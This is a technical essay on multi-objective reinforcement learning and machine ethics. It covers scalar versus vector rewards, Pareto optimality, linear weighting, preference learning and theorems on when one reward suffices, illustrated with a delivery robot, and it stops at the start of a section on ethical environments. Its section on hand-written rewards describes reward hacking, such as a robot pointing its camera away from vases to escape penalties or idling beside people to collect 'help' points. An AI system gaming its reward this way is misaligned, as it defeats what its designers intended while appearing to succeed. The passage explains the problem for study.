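# Aligning Reinforcement Learning Agents with Ethical Values That One Reward Cannot Capture

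## Reinforcement learning with one reward and with several

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, by trial and error. After each action in its environment, the agent receives a number called the reward, and it gradually learns to favour the actions that lead to the largest total reward. Engineers have used the method for games, robots and power systems. In most of this work, a single reward represents everything the agent is supposed to achieve.

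*MORAL* (Peschl, Oliehoek and colleagues, 2022) uses a small simulation of a delivery robot that has to bring parcels to their addresses, stop for people in its way who need help, and break nothing as it goes. The robot moves on a grid of 16 by 16 squares with twelve delivery points, twelve people in need of help, twelve dirty floor tiles, and eight vases that break if the robot steps on them. It has 50 steps, so helping people leaves less time for deliveries. The obvious reward, one point per delivery, has no term for the people or the vases, so it favors a straight path through a vase over a detour around it. In the paper's experiments, agents broke more vases when the delivery reward carried more weight.

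An easy repair is to add points for helping and subtract points for breakages. Someone then has to decide how many points each is worth, for example whether a broken vase counts as much as half a parcel or three parcels. People do not normally trade these things against each other, and the people along the robot's route may well choose different numbers.

### States, policies and returns

The standard mathematical description of such a task is the Markov decision process. At each step the environment is in some state, which for the robot consists of its own position, the parcels still to deliver, and the locations of people and vases. The agent takes an action, such as stepping north or handing over a parcel. The environment then moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and the action, and the agent receives its reward. A policy is the agent's rule for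 choosing an action in each state. It can specify a single action or give probabilities for several, such as a 70% chance of turning left at a particular corner.

One run of the task from start to finish is an episode, and the total reward over an episode is the return. Later rewards often count for less:

$$G = r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \dots$$

Here $r_1, r_2, \dots$ are the rewards at successive steps and $\gamma$, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a parcel that arrives on the tenth step adds only $0.9^9 \approx 0.39$ to the return, so the agent earns more by delivering early. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a parcel that arrives on the fiftieth step still adds about 0.61. Tasks with a definite end do not need discounting.

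The same policy can earn different returns on different runs because of chance, so researchers judge it by its expected return, the average over many episodes. When the reward is scalar, meaning a single number at each step, every policy has one score, so for any two policies, one is better or they tie. Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues (2014), in *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making*, recall a classical theorem that if a scalar-reward task runs indefinitely with discounting, at least one optimal policy chooses actions without randomising and uses only the current state.

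All this makes the scalar reward convenient. Richard Sutton, one of the founders of the field, also defends it on principle. His "reward hypothesis" is that whatever we mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single scalar reward. Roijers and colleagues dispute an apparent implication of this hypothesis, that a designer can always convert a task with several objectives into a task with one.

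### Reward vectors and the Pareto front

Multi-objective reinforcement learning keeps the objectives apart. At each step the agent receives a reward vector, a list with one number for each objective. The robot might receive $(1, 0, 0)$ for a delivery, $(0, 1, 0)$ for helping someone and $(0, 0, -1)$ for stepping on a vase. In the notation of Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues (2021), in *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, the reward function gives $d \geq 2$ numbers where the ordinary one gives a single number, and the rest of the decision process stays as it was. Discounting and adding work column by column, so the expected return of a policy $\pi$ is a vector too:

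$$\mathbf{V}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\mathbf{r}_1 + \gamma \mathbf{r}_2 + \gamma^2 \mathbf{r}_3 + \dots\right]$$

This is the earlier formula for the return, with a reward vector (in bold) at each step instead of a single reward. $\mathbb{E}_{\pi}$ is the average over episodes in which the agent follows $\pi$.

Hayes and colleagues use the example of a robot that smashes a vase to explain why it is worth keeping rewards separate. Suppose someone asks why the robot did not swerve. If it has one reward, the only explanation is that swerving would have lowered the expected total reward by, say, 3.451. If it has a reward vector, the explanation might be that swerving would have saved the vase but raised the chance of hitting the family dog by half a percentage point. People can then dispute the estimate of the risk to the dog, or accept it and argue that the robot should have swerved anyway.

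If we keep the columns separate, we can no longer rank the policies in a single order. Here are four policies for the delivery robot, with invented figures for their average undiscounted returns per episode.

| Policy | Parcels delivered | People helped | Vases (−1 for each one broken) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rusher | 10 | 1 | −4 |
| Courier | 8 | 1 | 0 |
| Helper | 3 | 8 | 0 |
| Drifter | 3 | 6 | −1 |

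Helper delivers as many parcels as Drifter, helps more people and breaks fewer vases, so anyone who cares about these three things, whatever their priorities, has a reason to prefer Helper and none to prefer Drifter. Helper is said to "dominate" Drifter, meaning that it does at least as well on every objective and better on at least one. A policy that no other policy dominates is Pareto-optimal. If these four were the only policies available to the robot, Rusher, Courier and Helper would be Pareto-optimal, and their return vectors would make up the Pareto front.

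None of those three policies dominates another. Rusher delivers two more parcels than Courier but breaks four more vases, and whether that is a worthwhile trade-off depends on the value of parcels and vases. A policy can also be Pareto optimal without behaving decently. A policy that delivered eleven parcels, helped nobody and broke all eight vases would be on the Pareto front, because no other policy delivers eleven parcels.

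### Linear weighting

The most common way to choose is linear weighting, which multiplies each objective by a fixed weight and adds up the results. Hayes and colleagues use positive weights that sum to 1. With weights of 0.6 for parcels, 0.3 for people and 0.1 for vases, Rusher scores $0.6 \times 10 + 0.3 \times 1 + 0.1 \times (-4) = 5.9$. The next table gives the scores under three sets of weights, each listed in the order parcels, people, vases. The highest score in each column is in bold.

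| Policy | 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | 0.5, 0.2, 0.3 | 0.3, 0.5, 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rusher | **5.9** | 4.0 | 2.7 |
| Courier | 5.1 | **4.2** | 2.9 |
| Helper | 4.2 | 3.1 | **4.9** |
| Drifter | 3.5 | 2.4 | 3.7 |

Drifter cannot win with any positive weights, but each of the other three wins with some. Only the ratios between the weights matter. These ratios are the exchange rates that the robot's designer was missing, which makes the weights look much less like technical settings. Rusher beats Courier as long as a vase counts for less than half a parcel, and Courier beats Helper as long as helping one person counts for less than five sevenths of a parcel.

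The ratios also explain why adjusting weights can be frustrating. Suppose a designer starts with no penalty for vases and slowly raises it, with the people weight held low. Breakages stay at four until the weight on a vase passes half the weight on a parcel. Then Courier scores higher than Rusher, and breakages drop straight to zero. Hayes and colleagues warn of this with the example of a power plant, where doubling the weight on output may not double the output.

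Linear weighting owes much of its popularity to its compatibility with ordinary reinforcement learning algorithms. The weighted sum of the total rewards equals the total of the weighted sums at each step, so the designer can apply the weights at every step and give the agent a single scalar reward. Vamplew, Foale and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, acknowledge that this approach is simple but caution that a weighted sum may fail to capture the behaviour people intended, since some trade-offs are not linear.

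Even when a weighted sum would suffice, someone has to set the weights. Roijers and colleagues imagine a planner whose new railway line would speed up a city's transport but block a beautiful view. Pricing the view by the fall in nearby house prices would force the planner to weigh hypothetical trade-offs in money, which is unnatural, and people generally find it easier to choose between actual alternatives.

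### From comparisons to scores

A pairwise comparison asks for just such a choice. A person looks at two trajectories, which are recorded sequences of states and actions, and picks the better one. To get from choices to scores, researchers mostly use a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. As Nathan Lambert presents it in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), each option $i$ has a hidden strength $p_i > 0$, and a judge prefers $i$ to $j$ with probability $p_i / (p_i + p_j)$. Writing each strength as $p_i = e^{r_i}$ allows the score $r_i$ to be any number, positive or negative, and gives the usual form of the Bradley–Terry model:

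$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{e^{r_i}}{e^{r_i} + e^{r_j}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_i - r_j)}}$$

The probability of choosing one episode over another depends only on the difference between their scores. For a person with the weights 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2, two episodes whose totals match the rows for Helper and Courier score 4.9 and 2.9. The difference is 2, so the probability that this person picks the Helper episode is $1/(1 + e^{-2}) \approx 0.88$. The other 12 per cent allows for noise in human judgement. Equal scores would give a probability of 0.5. Doubling every score would keep the same ranking but raise the probability from 0.88 to 0.98, so the size of the scores also reflects how consistent the person's choices are.

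In practice, researchers observe the choices and have to infer the scores from them. Paul Christiano and colleagues did this for reinforcement learning in *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017). They showed people pairs of short clips of an agent's behavior, scored each clip by summing its predicted rewards, and adjusted the reward function until the predicted probabilities fitted people's choices. They liken the scores to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings estimates the chance that one beats the other.

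The usual measure of fit is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual choice. In the robot example, this is 0.13 for a choice of Helper and 2.13 for a choice of Courier, so a surprising answer moves the rewards much more than an expected one. The method has changed little since. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) presents the same formula and measure as the standard framework, and *The Ethical Decision Head* (2026) applies both to self-driving cars, with annotators marking which of two trajectories was more ethically appropriate.

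In the 2017 experiment, people comparing two clips could pick one, say the two were equally good, or say they were unable to compare them. Christiano and colleagues treated "equally good" as an even split and left "unable to compare" out of the data. Their formula cannot represent that answer, since any two scores yield some probability that one clip is preferred. The omission is probably harmless for clips of a simulated robot, but it matters a good deal for ethics, where "I can't compare these" may be a considered answer to a choice between a vase and a person's dignity.

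### Conflict within a person, disagreement between people

One person's values can conflict with each other, even when nobody else disagrees. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) gives the example of someone who pursues an income to support a family, but finds that the demands of the work undermine that commitment. The psychologist Shalom Schwartz made such conflicts part of a general theory, whose refined version arranges 19 basic values in a circle according to which are compatible and which conflict. *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (2026) builds on that theory to fit language models to individual users. Like Schwartz, it treats none of the 19 values as good or bad in itself.

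People can also rank the same values differently. Suppose a shopkeeper on the robot's route holds the weights 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, while a neighbour who walks with a frame holds 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2. Both agree that parcels, people and vases all matter, but the shopkeeper chooses Rusher and the neighbour chooses Helper, and each is sure of their choice. Further reflection by either would not settle the disagreement, because they lack a rule for whose weights count and by how much. Roijers and colleagues note that exact weights are especially hard to specify when the designer is a committee or a legislature whose members have different agendas.

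Vamplew and colleagues use separate functions in one model to handle conflict between values and disagreement between people. The reward vector has one entry for each value. Each person $i$ has a utility function $u_i$, which handles conflict between values by turning the vector of returns into that person's own score. A further function handles disagreement between people by combining the scores of everyone affected. In 2024 they knew of no existing agent that worked this way. They also noted that most multi-objective algorithms are efficient only for a few objectives, typically two to four in published work, whereas even the older version of Schwartz's theory would require ten.

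People can also disagree about what a value means. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the definition of a value in a given task from the priority that someone gives it. The neighbour and the shopkeeper might both put helping first and still disagree about whether carrying a bag for someone who never asked counts as help.

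Most researchers who want an ethical agent put the ethics into the reward. *Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics* (Vishwanath, Dennis and Slavkovik, 2024) reviewed the literature up to the start of 2024 and found that 22 papers changed the reward function and eight changed the policy, with a few changing both. Most of the papers did not specify who decides right and wrong for the agent. Some designers write the reward by hand. Others have a program infer it from comparisons or, in inverse reinforcement learning, from recordings of people doing the task. We therefore need to know why hand-written rewards struggle with values that conflict within a person and between people, and whether learned rewards cope any better or still require someone to make the same moral choices.

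## When several values can be expressed as one number, and when they cannot

Better engineering can find a single reward that expresses a set of values only if such a reward exists. Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis implies that one always does. In *Reward is enough* (2021), Sutton, David Silver, Satinder Singh and Doina Precup went further and proposed that reward maximisation could account for intelligence itself. They acknowledged that an agent may have several objectives, but wrote that "a scalar reward signal can represent weighted combinations of objectives", and different attitudes to risk. They regarded multi-objective methods as solutions to special cases, and the maximisation of one cumulative reward as the general problem. Sutton had been blunter after a 2015 talk on multi-objective reinforcement learning, when he said that "there is no such thing as a multiobjective problem",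 as Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley recall in *Scalar reward is not enough for aligned AGI*.

Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, agreed that a scalar can represent a weighted combination of values but objected that people's trade-offs often take other forms. Some sensible compromises do not score highest under any set of weights, and a strict priority, such as safety first and speed second, has no scalar equivalent. They also reversed the argument about generality, saying that a method for vectors can handle scalars, which are vectors with one entry, but not the other way round. But this assumes what is in dispute, because if every vector problem converts into a scalar one, as Sutton holds, scalar methods already cover them all.

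The critics' evidence from biology is also weaker than it looks. A single formula could combine pain and hunger, even though pain calls for an immediate response, hunger can wait for hours or days, and animals have separate bodily systems for the two. Hamidi and Deacon (2025) concede this in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, although they side with the critics. A fixed function of several drives yields one number, and if the weights change with context, the state description can include that context. In their view, the difficult drives are those that keep something within a limit, such as preventing body temperature from falling too low, because the animal is not trying to maximise anything.

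### A compromise that no weights select

Suppose the delivery robot leaves its depot each morning by one of three doors, and the door determines how many parcels it delivers and how many people it helps that day. Door A leads to an office district, where the robot delivers 10 parcels and meets nobody who needs help. Door B leads to a care home, where it helps 10 people and delivers no parcels. Door C leads to an ordinary street, where it delivers 4 parcels and helps 4 people. Written as (parcels, people), the returns are A (10, 0), B (0, 10) and C (4, 4).

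Many people would choose C. If parcels have a weight $w$ between 0 and 1 and people have the weight $1-w$, A scores $10w$, B scores $10(1-w)$, and C scores $4w + 4(1-w) = 4$. For every $w$, at least one of A and B scores 5 or more, so C never wins. On a graph with parcels on one axis and people on the other, C lies between the origin and the straight line from A to B, in what Vamplew and colleagues would call a concave region of the Pareto front. If C yielded (6, 6) instead, it would lie beyond the line and would win for any $w$ between 0.4 and 0.6.

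The robot could also toss a fair coin each morning to decide between A and B. It would then average 5 parcels and 5 people a day, which beats C on both counts. Anyone who cares only about averages should therefore give up C, and loses nothing by using weights that never select it. But on any given day, either nobody gets help or no parcels arrive, so someone who needs a little of both every day has good reason to prefer C. The section on rules for choosing between conflicting objectives discusses this per-episode criterion.

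Even when policies are judged by their averages, a scalar reward cannot express some preferences. Max-min scores each policy by the objective it serves worst. Applied to averages, it gives 0 to A, 0 to B, 4 to C and 5 to the coin toss, and no other mixture of the three doors reaches 5, so the coin toss is the only best policy. No scalar reward can reproduce this result, because the expected return of the toss is the average of the returns for A and B, and an average cannot exceed both. If the toss is optimal, then A and B are too, so the reward also rates a robot that goes to the offices every day as optimal.

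### The five conditions

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out which preferences a scalar reward can represent. They begin with histories, which are records of what the agent observed and did. Since actions have uncertain results, they consider preferences between lotteries, meaning sets of possible histories with a probability for each. Four of their conditions come from the theory of expected utility that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s. For any lotteries $X$, $Y$ and $Z$:

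- Completeness: $X$ is at least as good as $Y$, or $Y$ is at least as good as $X$, or both, in which case they are equally good.
- Transitivity: if $X$ is at least as good as $Y$, and $Y$ at least as good as $Z$, then $X$ is at least as good as $Z$.
- Independence: if $X$ is at least as good as $Y$, then a chance $p$ of $X$ with $Z$ otherwise is at least as good as the same chance of $Y$ with $Z$ otherwise, and the reverse also holds.
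- Continuity: if $Y$ ranks between $X$ and $Z$, then some gamble between $X$ and $Z$ is exactly as good as $Y$.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that anyone whose preferences meet these four conditions ranks lotteries by the expected value of some utility function. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022), in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, explain how to construct this function. The best outcome gets a utility of 1 and the worst gets 0. If someone thinks door B gives the best day and door A the worst, and is indifferent between door C and a gamble with a 70% chance of B and a 30% chance of A, then C has a utility of 0.7. Without completeness, the person might be unable to compare C with the gamble, and without continuity, there might be no probability of B that makes them indifferent between the two. The values 1 and 0 are arbitrary, so the numbers have no meaning by themselves.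 Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, apply this point to rewards, arguing that a reward of 7 has meaning only through the preferences it helps to encode.

A utility function scores a whole history, whereas a reward arrives step by step. Bowling and colleagues note that a designer could always define the reward for a step as the change in utility it brings. That reward may depend on everything that has happened so far, so the agent, or whoever supplies the reward, would need a complete memory. Ordinary reinforcement learning uses a Markovian reward, one that depends only on the latest step. This requires a fifth condition, temporal $\gamma$-indifference. Put the same step $t$ in front of two histories, and the difference in value between them must shrink by a factor $\gamma(t)$ between 0 and 1 that depends only on $t$. The utility of a history $h$ with $t$ in front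 is then

$$u(t \cdot h) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\,u(h)$$

where $r(t)$ is the reward for the step. This is the discounted return of the previous section, except that the discount factor may differ from step to step. Under their interpretation of the hypothesis, Bowling and colleagues proved that a Markovian reward can represent someone's preferences if and only if all five conditions hold.

Ordinary ideas of fairness can break the condition about time. Suppose two neighbours both want help and someone thinks the robot should take turns. Helping either one is equally good at first, but once the robot has helped one, helping the other is better. The earlier step has made one of two equally good options better, which no discount factor can do. Including the past in the state fixes this, for instance by recording whom the robot helped last. Bowling and colleagues suggest this remedy for a similar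 case involving risk.

The remedy can slow learning because it gives the agent little feedback. Vamplew and colleagues describe a task in which the agent must maximise one objective once another has reached a threshold within the episode. The agent has to keep running totals for both objectives in its state, and it gets no reward until the episode ends, because a later step could still push the total for the thresholded objective back below the threshold.

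No amount of memory can fix a violation of independence. Someone who applies max-min to averages prefers C to A, by 4 to 0. Mixing each of them half and half with B reverses that preference, because the mixture of C and B averages (2, 7), which scores 2, while the mixture of A and B is the coin toss, which scores 5. Rules that set limits on averages cause similar problems. If the robot must maximise parcels while helping at least five people a day on average, the coin toss is again the only best policy. Bowling and colleagues show that such constrained tasks can violate both independence and continuity.

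A defender of the reward hypothesis can reply that such rules do not describe coherent goals. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh give an intuitive argument for independence, in which a coin decides whether someone gets the common alternative or their choice of $X$ and $Y$. The coin has been tossed, but the person has not yet looked at it. If it landed on the common alternative, the choice between $X$ and $Y$ makes no difference, and if it did not, the person should choose whichever they prefer. Max-min on averages does run into difficulty here. Once the robot's coin has come up A, the robot faces a day of ten parcels and no help, and the same rule now favours tossing again, so the robot has to stick to a plan that the rule no longer supports.

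The other response is that a fair procedure has value even though its result may be lopsided, so the toss is better than choosing either door. This view seems reasonable, and a designer who holds it cannot express it with a scalar reward for parcels and help.

### Safety before everything else

Continuity fails when someone treats an outcome as infinitely bad. Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, state this as a "Safety First" condition, under which any chance of the terrible outcome is worse than any safe lottery. Suppose the possible outcomes are a safe day with 10 parcels, a safe day with 4 parcels, and a day on which the robot injures someone. Continuity requires some gamble between the 10-parcel day and the injury to be exactly as good as the 4-parcel day. But the gamble is better than the 4-parcel day if the chance of injury is zero and worse if the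 chance is even one in a billion, so no chance of injury makes the two equally good.

In 1954, Melvin Hausner proved a theorem about preferences that violate continuity but satisfy the other three von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions. As Shakerinava and colleagues restate it, the utilities for such preferences are vectors compared in lexicographic order, meaning that later entries matter only when all earlier ones tie. Lexicographic order is therefore more than an arbitrary alternative to weights, because preferences that violate only continuity always lead to it.

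Shakerinava and colleagues extend Hausner's theorem to tasks with many steps, which gives a lexicographic Markov decision process. Each step yields a reward vector, and the agent compares expected returns lexicographically. If there is only one infinitely bad outcome, a vector with two entries is enough. In their example, an agent plans over four steps, and moving on from some states carries a 10% chance of disaster. In one state the agent gives up a high reward to take a safer route, and in another, where both routes are equally dangerous, it takes the one with the higher reward. They also report that optimal policies in these tasks keep many convenient properties of the scalar case that optimal policies in constrained tasks lack.

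Strict priority is often too strong a description of what people want. Every route through a busy street carries some risk of injury, and two routes will almost never carry exactly the same risk. If safety came strictly first, the number of parcels would hardly ever affect the robot's choice, and the safest policy might be to stay in the depot. Most people who say that safety comes first accept tiny risks for ordinary conveniences, so they probably have a break-even probability, however small, which a scalar reward with a very large penalty for injuries could represent. Even for someone who does want strict priority, a large enough finite weight may select the same best policy in a particular task, as the next section explains.

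### Options that nobody can rank

Completeness requires an answer to every comparison, although the answer may be "equally good". Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024), in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, think this may exclude some goals that people have. They draw on the philosopher Ruth Chang, who points out that a stick cannot simply be greater than a billiard ball, only greater in some respect, such as length or mass. Similarly, the question of whether justice is better than happiness might have no answer until someone specifies in what respect or for what purpose.

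Incommensurability is easily confused with incomparability. Values are incommensurable if there is no common unit for measuring them, as with a walk on the beach and a good breakfast. Options are incomparable if neither is better and they are not equally good. Incommensurable values can still produce comparable options. In the previous section, for example, Helper dominated Drifter, so we could tell which was better without assigning a value to a vase.

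Philosophers have a test for telling incomparable options from equally good ones. Suppose someone cannot rank Rusher, which delivers ten parcels and breaks four vases, against Helper, which delivers three parcels and helps eight people. If the two were equally good, one extra parcel would make Rusher better. But many people still could not rank them if Rusher delivered eleven parcels, so they do not regard the two as equal. This suggests that the policies are incomparable but does not prove it, because one may be better by the person's own standards even if they have not worked out which. An extra parcel would not resolve that uncertainty either.

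In 1962 the economist Robert Aumann studied utility theory without completeness. Under suitable conditions, some utility function still agrees with every preference a person has. But it also assigns numbers to options the person cannot rank, so no one can tell from the numbers alone whether the person prefers one option to another or cannot rank the two. Efe Ok and other economists later represented incomplete preferences without this loss by using a set of utility functions. One lottery is at least as good as another exactly when every function in the set gives it at least as high an expected utility. This is Pareto dominance again, with utility functions in place of objectives.

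Suppose an undecided person finds both the shopkeeper's and the neighbour's weights from the previous section reasonable. This person prefers Helper to Drifter, because Helper scores higher under both the shopkeeper's weights (4.2 to 3.5) and the neighbour's (4.9 to 3.7). They cannot rank Rusher and Helper, because Rusher scores higher under the shopkeeper's weights (5.9 to 4.2) but lower under the neighbour's (2.7 to 4.9). They cannot rank Rusher and Drifter for the same reason.

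A robot with such preferences must still act, and it can end up worse off if it accepts any swap that is not clearly for the worse. It might swap Helper for Rusher and then Rusher for Drifter, which is plainly worse than Helper. It can avoid this by never accepting an option worse than one it has already turned down, or by asking a person whenever its utility functions rank the options differently. A single score also avoids the problem, but only by ranking options that the person did not rank. The section on learning from comparisons discusses whether a system that learns from people should treat "I can't compare these" as information.

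Hamidi and Deacon illustrate incomparability with an example from evolution, in which grass and grasshoppers each succeed in their own niche and neither is the better organism. That may well be true, but evolution has no preferences, so the example does little to show that a person's values are incomplete.

### Why only weighted sums work

Designers usually have a more specific problem than the one Bowling and colleagues solved. They already have a reward for each value and a rule for combining the returns, and they want to know whether a single reward could replace them all. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, answer this for rules that use expected returns. They require the single reward to be Markovian and to rank every policy just as the rule does, in the same environment and with the same discount factor. They prove that if such a reward exists, some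 weighted sum of the original rewards also gives that ranking.

The proof uses a count of how often a policy takes each action in each state, with later visits discounted. In the three-door example, these counts are the probabilities of choosing each door. A policy's expected return is the sum of each count multiplied by the reward for that state and action, so for any scalar reward it is a linear function of the counts. The rule depends only on the expected return for each value, so two policies with the same expected return for every value must get the same score from the single reward.

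Skalse and Abate show that the possible visit counts can vary slightly in every available direction, so the same condition holds beyond the counts that policies produce. The conclusion then follows from linear algebra, because a linear function that stays fixed whenever several other linear functions all stay fixed must be a weighted sum of them.

They then apply the theorem to four popular rules. Each fails except when there is no real conflict to settle. In the table, two rewards are equivalent if they rank all policies in the same order, and opposite if they rank them in reverse order.

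| Rule | How it ranks policies | When a scalar reward can still express it |
|---|---|---|
| Lexicographic | By the top objective, with each lower one used only to break ties | Every pair of rewards is equivalent or opposite, apart from rewards that are the same for all policies |
| Max-min | By the objective with the lowest expected return | One objective is never higher than any of the others, whatever the policy |
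| Counting thresholds | By how many objectives reach their required level | No choice of policy changes which levels are reached |
| Constraint | By the first objective until it reaches a required level, then by the second | The two rewards are equivalent, or no policy exceeds the level, or every policy reaches it |

For example, if the number of people the robot helped could never exceed the number of parcels it delivered, max-min would mean helping as many people as possible, and one reward would be enough.

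Skalse and Abate note that their theorem resembles one the economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955. Harsanyi considered a group of people who each rank lotteries by expected utility. He assumed that the group does the same, and that whenever every member is indifferent between two lotteries, the group is too. It follows that the group's utility is a weighted sum of the members' utilities. With values in place of people and trajectories in place of outcomes, this result looks like the theorem about rewards. But neither proof follows directly from the other. Harsanyi assumed a finite number of outcomes and considered every possible lottery over them, whereas a reinforcement learning task may have infinitely many trajectories, and the only lotteries available are those that some policy produces.

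Many people read Harsanyi's theorem as an argument for utilitarianism, the view that we should maximise total well-being. Peter Diamond objected in 1967 that a group's preferences need not satisfy independence. If two people have equal claims on something they cannot share, tossing a coin seems fairer than giving it to one of them, but a weighted sum rates the toss no higher than the better of the two outright gifts. The robot's choice between doors A and B has the same structure.

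Harsanyi's theorem also does not determine the weights. Each person's utility function has an arbitrary unit, so doubling one person's numbers leaves that person's preferences unchanged but doubles their influence on the sum. To set the weights, someone has to decide how one person's gains compare with another's.

A related result by Skalse and Abate counts against Silver and colleagues' remark about risk. They give the example of someone who prefers a reliable return of 5 to an even chance of 11 or nothing, although the gamble averages 5.5. Economists model such caution with a utility function in which each extra unit adds less than the one before. Skalse and Abate prove that, with a discount factor of at least 0.5, replacing one Markovian reward with another cannot transform the returns in this way across all conceivable trajectories. It can only stretch or shift them. They acknowledge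 exceptions in particular environments, such as one where the agent never returns to a state, but a designer would need to know the environment in detail to use them.

Some values also concern what remains possible, whether or not it happens. A robot should perhaps park so that a wheelchair user could get past, even if none comes by. In any one known environment, a designer can list the positions where the robot would block the way and penalise them. But the robot will not always work on the same street, and Skalse and Abate show that no single reward captures this kind of requirement in every environment.

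### Rankings, best policies and unknown weights

"One reward cannot capture this" can mean at least three things, and people who argue about scalar rewards sometimes have different ones in mind.

Saying that values cannot be expressed as one number can mean that no scalar reward ranks all policies in the desired order. Skalse and Abate prove this for every rule on expected returns that is not a weighted sum. The full order matters because training rarely finds the best policy in a complicated environment, and a reward is more likely to guide learning well if it also ranks the imperfect policies correctly. Partly for this reason, Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023) define expressive power by rankings in *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*. They compared 17 ways of specifying an objective and found no easy replacement for the usual one.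 The most expressive of the 17 are probably too hard to optimise in general, and several of the practical ones can each express tasks that the others cannot.

The claim that one reward cannot capture several values can also mean that no scalar reward makes the desired policy optimal, which is usually false. If the designer knows which action the policy takes in each state, a reward of 0 for that action and −1 for any other makes the policy optimal. In the example, a reward can make the robot choose door C by giving one point for that door. Starting with five points and subtracting half a point for every parcel delivered and every person helped gives the same rewards, 0 for A, 0 for B and 1 for C. This reward leads the robot to the right door, but it penalizes deliveries and help, so it would be a terrible guide to any other choice. A designer who already knew the right action in every state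 would also hardly need reinforcement learning.

A few policies cannot be singled out even this way. One is the coin toss, and another, mentioned by Skalse and Abate, is playing rock, paper and scissors with equal probability. They also show that some sets of acceptable policies cannot be singled out. Suppose the robot may pass people on the left or on the right, as long as it always uses the same side. If a reward makes both conventions optimal, switching between them from one place to the next is optimal too, and people would keep bumping into the robot. Including the chosen side in the state would solve this problem, as a similar change did for taking turns.

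Finally, people may mean that nobody knows the right weights. This can be true even when a weighted sum would represent the desired trade-off perfectly, and theorems about what rewards can express won't help find the weights. In their work on avoiding side effects, Vamplew and colleagues found that, for some problems, tuning a single-objective agent until it behaved safely took far more time than tuning a multi-objective one. They add that an agent trained on a combined reward has to learn a new policy when priorities change, whereas one trained on the separate rewards can reuse much of what it learned. These are good reasons to keep rewards separate, but they concern convenience and flexibility, so Sutton could accept them and keep his hypothesis.

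## Writing ethical reward functions by hand

Even if the people responsible for the delivery robot agree that a weighted sum can express what they want, someone still has to choose the values, decide which events count for or against each one, assign points to those events, and set the weights. A mistake at any of these steps can produce an agent that earns a high reward while behaving badly by its designers' standards.

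### From values to points

A value that the designer leaves out has a weight of zero, so the agent will give up any amount of it for the smallest gain in something else. If the designer forgets noise, for example, the robot will run its loudest motor at midnight to save a second. Published work often does not explain where the list of values comes from. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) notes that several approaches do not clearly specify how they obtain or represent their moral values.

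The designer then has to tie each value to something the robot can detect. No sensor detects helping, so the designer picks a proxy, a measurable event that usually accompanies helping, such as stopping next to a person for one step. The robot's return depends only on the proxy, so it can earn points by stopping next to people who need nothing, or by rolling back and forth beside the same person. If the penalty for a broken vase depends on the robot's own camera, the robot can avoid the penalty by pointing the camera elsewhere instead of steering round the vase. Researchers call this reward gaming, or reward hacking, and call the mismatch that allows it reward misspecification. Ghasemi and Crowley (2025), in *Toward Virtuous Reinforcement Learning*, argue that compressing many moral considerations into one number invites such gaming. One number probably does make gaming harder to notice,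 but separate rewards would not prevent it, since an agent can exploit a bad proxy in any component of a reward vector.

The points also need a scale. Under the weights 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3 for parcels, people and vases, the best of the robot's four policies was Courier, which breaks nothing. If the company starts recording each parcel as 2 euros of revenue instead of one delivery, Courier's score rises to 8.2 and Rusher's to 9.0, so the robot goes back to breaking four vases per episode, even though nobody's view of vases has changed. Rodriguez-Soto, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar (2021), in *Guaranteeing the Learning of Ethical Behaviour through Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, treat this as a known weakness of linear weighting, because the scale of the task reward heavily influences what the agent learns. Ghasemi and Crowley see a deeper version of the problem in rewards that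 combine several moral theories, which usually have no common unit.

A reward value can also contain a moral judgement that nobody has argued for. *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents* (Knoks and Slavkovik, 2026) discusses "Cake or Death", a toy problem from 2016 by David Abel, James MacGlashan and Michael Littman. The agent does not know whether it is ethical to bake a cake for three people or to kill them. It gets 1 point for baking if baking is ethical, 3 points for killing if killing is ethical, and it can ask a companion which is the case. The best policy is to ask first. But Knoks and Slavkovik point out that the rewards imply that killing three people is the morally best thing to do in one of the two cases. The example may be a joke, but a −10 in a serious reward function can commit its designer to an equally odd judgement, as the car experiment below illustrates.

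Designers usually set the weights by trial and error. According to *Beyond Scalar Rewards: Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Preordered Objectives for Safe and Reliable Autonomous Driving* (2026), driving rewards that combine safety, efficiency and comfort are hard to tune and depend heavily on context, and badly set trade-offs have led agents to put comfort or efficiency before safety. The obvious remedy is to make the ethical weight very large, but designers must then work out how large it needs to be.

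### Finding a sufficient weight

Manel Rodriguez-Soto and his co-authors have worked on this question since 2021. They take the moral decisions as given and automate the last step, so that an ordinary learning algorithm learns to behave ethically. They call the result an ethical environment.

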